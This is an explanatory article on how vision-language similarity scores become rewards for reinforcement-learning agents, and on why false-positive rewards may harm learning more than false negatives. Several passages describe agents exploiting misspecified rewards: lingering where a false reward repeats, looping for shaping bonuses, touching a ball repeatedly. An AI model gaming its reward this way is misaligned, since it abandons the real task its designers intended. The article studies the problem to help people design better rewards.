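# False positives and false negatives in vision-language similarity rewards for reinforcement learning

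## How a similarity score becomes a reward, and the two ways it can be wrong

A vision-language similarity reward is a training signal for an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game. A vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together, turns the agent's camera view and a written instruction into two lists of numbers, and the closeness of the two lists is the reward. Writing an instruction such as "climb down the ladder" is easier than programming a reliable test of whether the agent has done it. But the score is sometimes wrong. It can reward behaviour that does not carry out the instruction (a false positive), or give little or no reward to behaviour that does (a false negative). *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that false positives damage learning more than false negatives do.

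### Reinforcement learning and the problem of sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state *s*, picks an action *a*, and receives a number, the reward, as the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode (one play-through, from start to reset). Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters a good deal over long tasks, since a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 0.6% at γ = 0.95.

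The simplest reward to write is a sparse one, which in the tasks of Huang and colleagues is +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It is also the hardest to learn from, because an agent that has never reached the goal has no signal about which of its actions helped. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game in which the player gets no reward until they cross a room full of drops and enemies and touch the first key. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a run in which an ordinary learning algorithm still scored 0 after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. A designer can instead write a dense reward, such as one based on the distance to the next waypoint, but dense rewards take a lot of work to design and tune.

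One way around this uses no instructions. The agent receives an intrinsic reward, a weighted bonus for reaching situations it has not met before, on top of the environment's reward. In a small world, a program can count visits and give a bonus of, say, 1/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so counting fails for them and the program has to estimate novelty.

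In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) computed an exploration bonus using two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second trains continually to predict the first one's output on the images the agent encounters. Its error is small on familiar images and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. With this method, known as RND, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

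A second method, DEIR, deals with novelty that has nothing to do with the agent. A television showing static produces endless new images, and an agent that seeks new images may settle down in front of it. Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *DEIR*, compare each new observation with every earlier one in the same episode and pay

$$r^{I}_t=\min_{i}\frac{\text{dist}^2(\text{observation}_i,\ \text{observation}_{t+1})}{\text{dist}(\text{history}_i,\ \text{history}_t)+\epsilon}$$

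where a trained network supplies the vectors for observations and histories, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The minimum means that a single close match anywhere in the episode wipes out most of the bonus. The derivation behind the formula aims to credit the novelty that the agent's own action brought about. Neither RND nor DEIR uses any information about the task, which makes them a natural yardstick: a language reward that cannot beat them is not earning its keep.

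### From a picture and a sentence to a number

Most similarity rewards now use CLIP or a related model. CLIP is a dual encoder, meaning it has separate networks for images and text that output vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of *N* pairs, then raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* mismatches. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involved over a billion combinations.

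The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an instruction *l* and a piece of behaviour τ, with *E* standing for the encoder,

$$\cos\big(E(l),E(\tau)\big)=\frac{E(l)\cdot E(\tau)}{\|E(l)\|\,\|E(\tau)\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths removes the effect of length. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the camera view becomes (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and "climb down the ladder" becomes (6, −2, 3), which has length 7. The numerator is 6 − 4 + 6 = 8, and the cosine is 8/21, or about 0.38. If "jump over the skull" becomes (6, −3, 2), also of length 7, the numerator is 6 − 6 + 4 = 4 and the cosine is about 0.19, so the camera view fits the ladder sentence better.

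The simplest way to turn this score into a reward is to give the agent the cosine similarity at every step. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) did this, scoring images of a simulated humanoid against sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The general idea is older than CLIP. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) trained a network to judge whether an agent was following an instruction, using only how often the agent had taken each action. On 15 short tasks within *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with the language reward completed 1,529 successful episodes on average, compared with 903 without it. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the action counts with video of a simulated robot arm. Each system learned to link words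 to behaviour from a few hundred to a few thousand descriptions that crowd workers had written for its environment. CLIP, released in 2021, learned to link words to images using data from across the internet. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) then introduced ELLM, in which a language model suggests sensible goals and the agent earns a reward when a caption of what it just did is close enough to one of them. ELLM uses the same cosine formula, but compares two pieces of text and has no image encoder.

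### The training loop, the pointer and the cap

A long task needs more than one instruction. In the setup of Huang and colleagues, an expert writes a walkthrough, an ordered list of sentences *l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ; the one for *Montezuma's Revenge* has 97. The program keeps an instruction pointer, a counter for the sentence that the agent is currently earning rewards for, and a running total of the similarity reward paid for that sentence. The pointer starts at the first sentence and the total at zero. Each time step then goes as follows:

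1. The agent picks an action. The environment returns the next state and its own reward, which is nearly always 0.
2. The program adds the step to a short memory of recent behaviour, τ.
3. The VLM encodes τ and the current sentence, and their cosine is the similarity reward for this step.
4. The program multiplies the similarity reward by a scaling factor and adds it to the environment's reward. The agent learns from the sum.
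5. The program also adds the unscaled similarity reward to the running total. Once the total reaches a cap of 2.0, the pointer moves to the next sentence and the total goes back to zero.

The fifth step is the only part of the loop that tests whether the agent has finished an instruction. If the view near a ladder scores 0.25 against "climb down the ladder", the agent reaches the cap of 2.0 in eight timesteps, whether it climbs or just stands beside the ladder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cap, a setting they took from earlier work, "does not guarantee semantic completion".

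A false positive that moves the pointer ahead too early can also cause a false negative later. If the agent climbs down the ladder after the pointer has moved on to "jump over the skull", the program scores the climb against the wrong sentence, and the agent may get very little reward for it.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* gives two descriptions of the procedure that don't quite agree. In the main text, earlier methods give a reward only when the score passes a preset threshold, and then continue to give it until the cap. The pseudocode in the appendix has no threshold and gives the raw cosine as the reward at every step. In the pseudocode, the pointer also stays on the last sentence while the total keeps resetting, so the final instruction has no effective cap. These may be mistakes in the write-up that aren't in the code, but they affect how many false positives to expect.

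The loop also doesn't closely match the older systems, although Huang and colleagues present the pointer and the cap as existing practice. The robot-arm system of Goyal and colleagues handled a single instruction, and they list moving through a sequence of instructions as future work. Du and colleagues' system has no pointer either. It rewards each goal at most once per episode, and when they removed that rule, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals.

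A further difference concerns what the agent earns by standing still. Goyal and colleagues, in both papers, paid for changes in the score, using a form known as potential-based shaping:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\phi_t-\phi_{t-1}$$

Here φ is the network's estimate of how well the behaviour so far fits the instruction. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent that lingers where φ is 0.5 receives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 per step, so it gains nothing by staying there. The loop above rewards the level of the score, so the same agent would collect 0.5 per step, before scaling, until it hit the cap. A wrongly high score therefore earns an agent more reward in this loop than it would have in the 2019 or 2020 systems.

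### Pixl2R and ELLM-

Huang and colleagues ran the loop with two reward models, which they named after the earlier work. Their Pixl2R gives CLIP only the latest video frame and, in effect, scores how well it matches the end state that the instruction describes. Their ELLM- scores a stretch of the trajectory, using the differences between its frames. Its encoder is either X-CLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on video-text pairs, or CLIP with an added recurrent network that processes frames in order. ELLM- replaces the language model that generates goals in the original ELLM with the expert's sentences.

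Neither is a faithful copy. The original PixL2R took a whole sequence of frames from three camera angles and output a learned relatedness score rather than a cosine similarity. Results for the 2024 Pixl2R therefore don't establish how well the 2020 system works.

A single frame of an agent halfway up a ladder does not show whether it is climbing or descending, so a reward model that receives only one frame should struggle with instructions about direction or order. Whether this hurts in practice depends on the task. In Goyal and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, the last frame usually shows how much of the task is done, and a version of their model that used only that frame did about as well as the full model, with an average of 133.5 successful episodes against 126.9. A version that averaged the frames together, and so lost their order, had 78.4, no better than using no language reward (79.4).

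In their 2024 work, Huang and colleagues used three test environments: *Montezuma's Revenge*; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and Minigrid, a maze of coloured shapes on a grid. None looks much like a photograph from the internet, so the researchers trained the encoders further on matched pairs of instruction and behaviour. They used about 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid, and about 300 hand-annotated pairs for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

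### False positives, false negatives and the missing line between them

Huang and colleagues define a false positive reward as a similarity reward above zero for behaviour that does not satisfy the current instruction. They define a false negative reward as a similarity reward close to zero for behaviour that does satisfy it.

Taken literally, the first definition counts nearly every step before the instruction is complete as a false positive, because the scores are almost always above zero. *CLIPScore* (2021), which used the same cosine to grade image captions, never found a negative value across four collections of text and images. A footnote in that paper, reproduced in *Faster Diffusion* (2023), gives the usual range as roughly 0 to 0.4. Getting a useful count therefore requires choosing a cutoff and treating only scores above it as rewards.

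CLIP's training does not supply that cutoff. The training loss depends only on how a true pair scores relative to the mismatches in its batch. Add 0.2 to every similarity in the batch and the loss stays exactly the same. A cosine of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning as "done" or "not done", and the usual range may shift with a different CLIP model or after further training. (Where to put the cutoff, and whether a strict one helps learning, is a separate matter.)

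Even with a cutoff, we can call a reward false only if we have another way of knowing what happened. In games, the engine's internal record can show this. For poses without a programmed test, Rocamonde and colleagues had a person watch the recordings and label how long the humanoid held the pose. They counted a trajectory as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time steps. Du and colleagues, who already used the terms "false negative reward" and "false positive reward" in 2023, compared the rewards from a trained captioning model with what the agent had achieved in Crafter. The reward missed 11% of achievements on average, but it missed "chop grass" every time. The human captions used to train the model described the result of that action, collecting a sapling, and the cosine similarity between "collect sapling" and "chop grass" was too low to count as a match. False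 positives were also common, often between achievements that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone".

The number of errors depends on which outside standard is chosen. Du and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if the agent attempted the right action in front of the right object, so an agent could be credited with mining stone while it had no pickaxe. Under a stricter standard, that reward is a false positive. Goyal and colleagues deliberately trained their network to give half credit to a correct trajectory that was half complete, because the reward was meant to provide intermediate feedback. Under the 2024 definition, that half credit is a false positive because the agent has not yet satisfied the instruction.

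Once there is a cutoff and a standard, two ratios summarise the errors. Precision is the share of rewarded cases that are true successes. Recall is the share of true successes that receive a reward. Here is an invented example with 1,000 short clips of behaviour:

| | Instruction fulfilled | Instruction not fulfilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 100 |
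| Not rewarded | 10 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The model handled 93% of the clips correctly, even though 60 of the 100 rewards it gave were wrong.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The same reward model rewards 80% of successes and about 6.3% of failures. If a beginner agent fulfils the instruction in only 5 of 1,000 clips, the model rewards 4 successes and about 63 failures, so its precision drops from 40% to about 6%. Precision measured on recordings of expert play can therefore be much higher than precision early in training, when the agent rarely fulfils the instruction.

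## The view that false positives do more harm

Huang and colleagues first compared agents trained with similarity rewards to agents trained with only a novelty bonus. Averaged over three tasks, the agents with similarity rewards scored 41% to 49% lower, even though an expert had written them a walkthrough. The researchers attributed the lower scores mainly to false positives.

The result is odd because a walkthrough should help a great deal. In the paper's model, an agent in a sparse-reward task changes its policy more or less at random until it first reaches the goal. A random walk takes about *D*² steps to travel a distance *D*, so a distance of 10 takes about 100 steps. If correct rewards divide that distance into ten equal stages, each stage takes about one step, and the whole distance takes about ten. In general, *k* equal stages cut the expected time by a factor of *k* if they lie along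 a reasonably direct route.

Earlier papers had also reported gains from language rewards, but Huang and colleagues think their tests were too easy. Goyal and colleagues got their gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* on separate short sub-tasks, and the agents struggled when Huang and colleagues tried to scale up to the full game. Du and colleagues simplified what their Crafter agent could see and do by using the game's internal records and ready-made sequences of actions. Huang and colleagues report that this agent did no better in the unmodified game than agents with only a novelty bonus.

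### Three tasks and one score

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent always starts from the same place and follows the 97-sentence walkthrough along one long, fixed route through a series of rooms, collecting keys, opening doors and avoiding enemies. If it makes a mistake, it often falls to its death.

The Minigrid task, "Go to seq", takes place in a three-by-three grid of small rooms. The agent must touch at least three objects in the stated order, and it receives a reward of 1 only if it completes the whole sequence. Training used 50 randomly generated versions with different layouts and targets, so memorising one route doesn't help.

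In Crafter, the agent has to find food and water, sleep safely, fight monsters, gather materials and build tools in a random two-dimensional world. The original game has no instructions, so Huang and colleagues added a fixed list that leads towards mining a diamond. They acknowledge that the list held the agents back. For example, it doesn't cover what to do when zombies attack. A low Crafter score may therefore reflect bad instructions, which would limit the agent even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

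For all three tasks, the researchers used a score from the Crafter benchmark:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt[N]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_N)}-1$$

Here *s*ₖ is the agent's success rate on sub-task *k*, and *N* is the number of sub-tasks. The formula is a geometric mean, shifted by 1 so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. It favours agents that have some success on every sub-task. With two sub-tasks and success rates in per cent, an agent that manages each half the time scores 50, while an agent that always manages one and never the other scores √101 − 1, or about 9. Huang and colleagues preferred this to the highest total reward because an agent can have one lucky run and never repeat it.

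The Minigrid and Crafter scores must use percentages, since they go well above 1. The *Montezuma's Revenge* scores could use percentages or fractions. If all 97 instructions count, an agent would score 0.174 by fully mastering about 22 of them (with fractions) or between three and four (with percentages) and failing the rest. Either way, even the best agents were far from finishing the walkthrough.

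### Similarity rewards against a novelty bonus

All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that alternates between playing and making small adjustments to the policy, and they differed only in the extra reward. The last column shows the average percentage difference from DEIR across the three tasks.

| Agent | Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
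|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | n/a |
| Pixl2R | Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 | −49% |
| ELLM- | Similarity | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R + DEIR | Both | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- + DEIR | Both | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

PPO with no extra reward scored higher than both similarity rewards on every task. The margins in *Montezuma's Revenge* are too small to mean much, with PPO scoring 0.151 and ELLM- scoring 0.150, give or take 0.004. The margins are far larger in Minigrid, where Pixl2R got about half of PPO's score, and in Crafter, where it got a little over half.

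A score below PPO's is hard to explain with false negatives alone. A reward model that missed every success would give no reward, so its agent would be the same as a PPO agent. To lower the score below PPO's, the model has to reward something that steers the agent away from the task.

The results for the combined agents are stronger evidence for the same point. DEIR alone scored 55.5 in Minigrid, and adding Pixl2R lowered the score to 17.3. If the similarity reward had merely been unhelpful, the agent should have kept most of the benefit from DEIR.

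Still, the table can't show which fault in the similarity rewards caused the harm. The similarity reward may have been so large that it outweighed the novelty bonus, or the agent may have collected *correct* rewards too many times. Huang and colleagues also found many false negatives alongside the false positives in Minigrid, which has the widest gaps. They ran separate experiments with deliberately injected errors to distinguish the effects of the two.

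It's also not entirely clear which novelty bonus the agents received. Huang and colleagues call it DEIR but cite the paper for NovelD, a different method, and their settings for *Montezuma's Revenge* list RND. This matters little for the comparison, since none of the three methods uses the instructions.

### Why a wrong reward might hurt more than a missing one

On this view, a false positive teaches the agent to repeat behavior that doesn't help. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. They also settled for easy actions that earned rewards, such as moving in some direction, and neglected the well-timed jumps that the game requires. A false negative doesn't reinforce unhelpful behavior. If the agent climbs down the ladder and gets no reward, it loses some help but can still explore as it would have without a reward model. Huang and colleagues support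 this explanation with a theorem about overestimates of future reward.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) had already made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, about robots that learn to match a picture of a goal. They wrote that a false positive encourages the robot to keep returning to a state that doesn't achieve the task, while a false negative is "much more tolerable". In a simulated reaching task with randomly flipped rewards, their agent could still learn with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

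Lin and colleagues consider false negatives tolerable provided that the agent still gets a reward for some other observation that meets the goal. Random misses meet this condition, because the agent will succeed again and get its reward next time, but systematic misses do not. The captioning reward of Du and colleagues missed "chop grass" every time, so repetition would not have taught the agent to do it. In a walkthrough, a systematic miss can also hold up every later instruction if the instruction pointer advances only after a reward.

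Work on robot reward models from 2026 gives a similar causal explanation. *RoboReward* (2026) says that over-rewarding failures reinforces the wrong behaviour, while under-rewarding successes weakens the learning signal, though it treats both errors as serious. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading robot reward models systematically over-rewarded unsafe, clumsy and superficially successful behaviour. They trace this to training data made up mostly of successes, and describe the resulting false positives as harmful.

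DEIR's result seems to conflict with this explanation. It did best, even though nearly all of its bonus also goes to behaviour that doesn't carry out the instruction. But DEIR gives very little bonus for seeing the same thing again within an episode, so the agent has to keep moving to keep getting it, whereas a similarity reward can reward the agent for staying where it is. The harm a false reward does should therefore depend heavily on whether the agent can collect it repeatedly.

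### A false reward that the agent can collect repeatedly

Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a goal that pays 1 and is 100 steps away. Heading straight there is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Now suppose that the agent is standing somewhere that falsely pays 0.1 per step. If it stays for ever, it collects

$$0.1\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10$$

That is about 27 times the value of the goal. Four steps of the false reward (0.39) are worth more than the goal. Staying put now earns the agent the most reward, so more training won't fix the problem, and a better learner will settle there more reliably.

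A lower discount factor makes the imbalance worse. At 0.95, which Huang and colleagues used for Minigrid and Crafter, the endless false reward is worth 2 and the goal about 0.006, so the ratio rises from 27 to nearly 340.

The cap of 2.0 per instruction changes this calculation. At 0.1 per step, the agent reaches the cap after 20 steps, which are worth 10 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 1.82. That's still five times the value of the goal, but the agent can now collect both. After reaching the cap, it can walk to the goal, which is then worth 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30, discounted to the start. Lingering and then going to the goal is worth about 2.12 in total, compared with 1.82 for lingering and never going, and 0.37 for going straight away. The best policy therefore still reaches the goal, but 20 steps late.

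The cap applies to each sentence separately. In the worst case, one spot scores 0.1 against all 97 sentences in turn, and the agent could stand there for 1,940 steps and collect 194 in undiscounted reward. The discounted value is 10 to several decimal places, the same as with no cap. Such a spot may be rare, but CLIP similarities seldom fall to zero even for the wrong sentence, so the agent normally gets some reward for standing still when the reward is the raw cosine.

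An agent that follows the walkthrough can also earn up to 2.0 per sentence, and it gets the goal reward at the end. So the cap works reasonably well if doing the task scores about as highly as idling. It works badly if an irrelevant view scores much higher than the correct behaviour, because the agent can reach each sentence's limit faster there.

These sums also leave out the scaling factor. If the program multiplies similarity rewards by less than about 0.037, even the uncapped total of 10 falls below the 0.37 from the goal. But a factor this small also shrinks the correct rewards, which are the reason for using a reward model.

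A repeatable reward can do all of this without being false. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that earns extra reward for getting to the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Each touch is real, so each reward is a true positive.

### A false reward that the agent can collect once

Now suppose the false reward of 0.1 is available only once per episode, at a dead end ten steps away, such as the bottom of a cliff. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 0.09. The goal, 100 steps away, is still worth 0.37, so the best policy is still to go to the goal. If the agent can get back out, the best policy may be to collect the 0.1 first, but it still reaches the goal.

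But the agent finds the nearby false reward of 0.1 before it finds the goal, and it can collect that reward again in every episode. Suppose its first move takes it into one of two corridors, one leading to the dead end and the other towards the goal. In the goal corridor, it reaches the goal by chance once in 1,000 attempts. If it chooses between the corridors evenly, it needs about 2,000 episodes on average to find the goal. If the false reward has taught it to choose the dead end 99% of the time, it needs about 100,000.

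A false negative in the goal corridor would leave the figure at 2,000. The agent would miss a useful hint but keep trying both corridors.

PPO is particularly vulnerable to this because it learns from the current policy's recent experience. As the agent visits the goal corridor less, it collects less of the experience that could correct the policy. RND counteracts this because its bonus for the dead end shrinks as the agent sees that view more often.

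A single small false reward can change which policy is best if collecting it rules out reaching the goal and the goal is far enough away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 0.1 reward at the dead end is worth more than the goal once the goal is about 240 steps away. A lower discount factor reduces that distance, to about 55 steps at 0.95.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

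Reward designers ran into these problems long before vision-language models. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported rewarding a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example in which a cyclist receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. The cyclist can therefore collect more than 100 by going back and forth forever. Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this, because a round trip then gives −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

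Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule, the potential-based shaping that Goyal and colleagues used. Each state *s* has a potential Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). The rule works because the terms cancel when we add them up over an episode. The first step contributes γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second, discounted by γ, contributes γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), which cancels the γΦ(*s*₁) from the first. After *T* steps, only the two ends are left, and the discounted total is

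$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(*s*₀) for every route from the same start, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best.

Suppose the potential is a similarity score that is falsely 0.5 at a dead end and 0 just outside. The agent receives 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 when it enters and loses 0.5 when it leaves. After discounting the second step, the two cancel exactly. If the episode ends inside, the last step gives a reward of −0.5, so the agent still gains nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can carry a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

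The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at terminal states, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses. In the basic form set out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the potential must also depend only on the state. A similarity score that depends on recent frames and the instruction pointer meets this second condition only if the state is defined to include both.

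Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless we know more about the environment. The loop that Huang and colleagues tested rewards the level of the score, so it lacks this guarantee, as do the usual novelty bonuses. Such rewards aren't necessarily harmful, and whether they change the best policy depends on calculations like the one above.

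A wrong potential is also a milder error than a wrong reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential as its estimate of future reward. A false positive in the potential is therefore a bad initial estimate, which experience can correct. False negatives may even do more harm in this setting, because an estimate that is too low may keep the agent away from a state and so never be corrected, while one that is too high draws the agent there to learn the true value.

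Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of reward with PPO in small Minigrid mazes. One bonus rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving away. An agent could get about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as for reaching the goal, by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which took six actions per round trip. All 20 runs with this bonus failed to learn the task. In a maze with a strip of lava, agents with a potential based on the shortest open path learned faster than agents with no added reward.

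But an added reward can change how an agent learns even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a potential based on straight-line distance, which ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Because the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, it was also zero in the lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore got about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and only about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying was never the best policy, since the added rewards came to the same total in every completed episode. Even so, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training, although they learned about as fast overall as agents with no added reward.

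## The view that better models make the errors tolerable

In 2023, a year before *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, two research groups trained agents with CLIP rewards. Both found that larger models gave better rewards and expected further gains as models improved. If they're right, it matters less whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, because a better model makes fewer of both.

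### A reward from competing descriptions

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, worked at Google DeepMind with CLIP models that they did not train any further. Since a raw cosine has no fixed meaning, they scored the camera view against the goal and against a set of negative descriptions, and asked how clearly the goal won:

$$p=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(o),E(l))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(\cos(E(o),E(l'))/\tau\big)}$$

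Here *o* is the camera view, *l* is the goal, and the sum runs over the goal and all the negatives, which are other goals from the same environment. This formula, a softmax, turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature τ (not the behaviour τ of earlier formulas) sets how much a small difference in similarity affects those probabilities. The agent receives a reward of 1 if *p* is above a threshold β and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when it receives a 1 or time runs out. The researchers drew the negatives at random and kept them fixed throughout training so that the same view would always earn the same reward.

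In this invented example, the goal is "lift the red mug", the temperature is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.9.

| Camera view | "Lift the red mug" | "Lift the blue ball" | "Lift the yellow duck" | *p* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug in hand | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Blue ball in hand | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Red mug on the table, untouched | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 1 |

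In the first row, the goal's similarity is higher than the other two by 0.03 and 0.05. Dividing these differences by the temperature gives 3 and 5, so *p* is 1/(1 + *e*⁻³ + *e*⁻⁵), or about 0.95. Adding the same amount to all three similarities does not change *p*.

The third row is a false positive. All three similarities are 0.02 lower than in the first row, but the gaps are the same, so the agent gets the full reward for looking at the mug. The softmax measures whether the goal fits better than the alternatives, and none of the alternatives describes an unlifted mug.

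Adding a negative close to the goal helps only if the model's scores separate the two. Suppose we add "find the red mug" to the negatives, and it scores 0.31 for the untouched mug. Then *p* drops to about 0.05 and the false positive disappears. But if the new description also scores 0.29 when the mug is in the agent's hand, *p* for the real success drops to 0.70, which is below the threshold and produces a false negative.

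### What the DeepMind agents learned

Baumli and colleagues tested this reward in two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home with a randomly generated layout, which the agent sees in first person. The agent's tasks were to find an object, lift an object, and pick up an object and place it near another. In AndroidEnv, the agent operates an emulated Android phone by touch, and its task was to open a named app. One version of this task used ten common apps, and a harder version added fifty less familiar apps.

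The researchers trained the agents only on the CLIP reward and evaluated them with the true reward, on goals held out from training. The true reward rose with the CLIP reward, although a systematic gap remained between them. The researchers saw no reward hacking within the training budget, which they defined as the true reward falling while the CLIP reward kept rising.

That definition is fairly narrow. An agent whose CLIP reward levels off at 0.9 while its true reward levels off at 0.6 would pass this test, even though a third of its rewards might be false. The finding also covers only the length of training they could run, and an agent that trains for longer has more time to find views that the model wrongly rewards.

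"Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards" tested the effect of model size by scoring a fixed set of Playhouse recordings with CLIP models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters and drawing a precision-recall curve for each. Each point on a curve is the precision and recall at one value of the threshold β. Raising β usually lowers recall and increases precision, while a better model moves the whole curve, giving higher precision at the same recall. Larger models had better curves, and agents trained with them also earned more true reward on the held-out goals. That the two improved together is the best evidence in the paper, because a model could easily do well on recordings and then fail once an agent learns to exploit its errors.

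Prompt wording mattered as well as model size. In AndroidEnv, a prompt that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than "Open [app]". The researchers suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures rather than give instructions.

### Goal-baseline regularization

Rocamonde and colleagues kept the plain cosine, paid at every step, and added an optional correction. The camera view contains a lot that has nothing to do with the task, such as the floor and the lighting. To filter this out, they wrote a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling", this baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the vectors for the camera view, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. The reward is

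$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

where proj*L* **s** is the point on the line nearest to **s**, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the cosine. At α = 1, only the position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" counts.

In a simple example, the baseline is **b** = (1, 0, 0), the goal is **g** = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third entry represents the background. One view shows a robot that is nearly kneeling against a distracting background, with **s** = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Another shows a robot that is mostly upright against a plain background, with **s** = (0.96, 0.28, 0). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with the goal, so the plain reward is the same for both. When projected onto the line through **b** and **g**, the first view is 90% of the way from the baseline to the goal and the second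 is 30% of the way. At α = 1, their rewards are 0.996 and 0.804.

Baumli and colleagues' negatives compete with the goal, whereas a baseline determines which differences between images count. A baseline can also discard something that matters, so Rocamonde and colleagues made its strength, α, adjustable. For kneeling, most intermediate values of α separated correct from incorrect poses better than either 0 or 1 did, and smaller CLIP models gained the most. But on the tasks that had failed without a baseline, α = 0.2 made little difference and higher values made the agents worse.

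### The humanoid tasks and the jump with model size

The main humanoid results used the plain cosine, with α = 0. The simulated robot succeeded 100% of the time on five of eight tasks: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. For each task, one of the researchers judged 100 recordings of the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so these rates show what the method can achieve but don't measure how reliably a new run would succeed.

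Rocamonde and colleagues think this robot, which has round feet, may be unable to stand on one leg. For the two arm poses, they suspect CLIP can't distinguish the goal from ordinary standing. If so, the robot received almost the full reward for the wrong pose.

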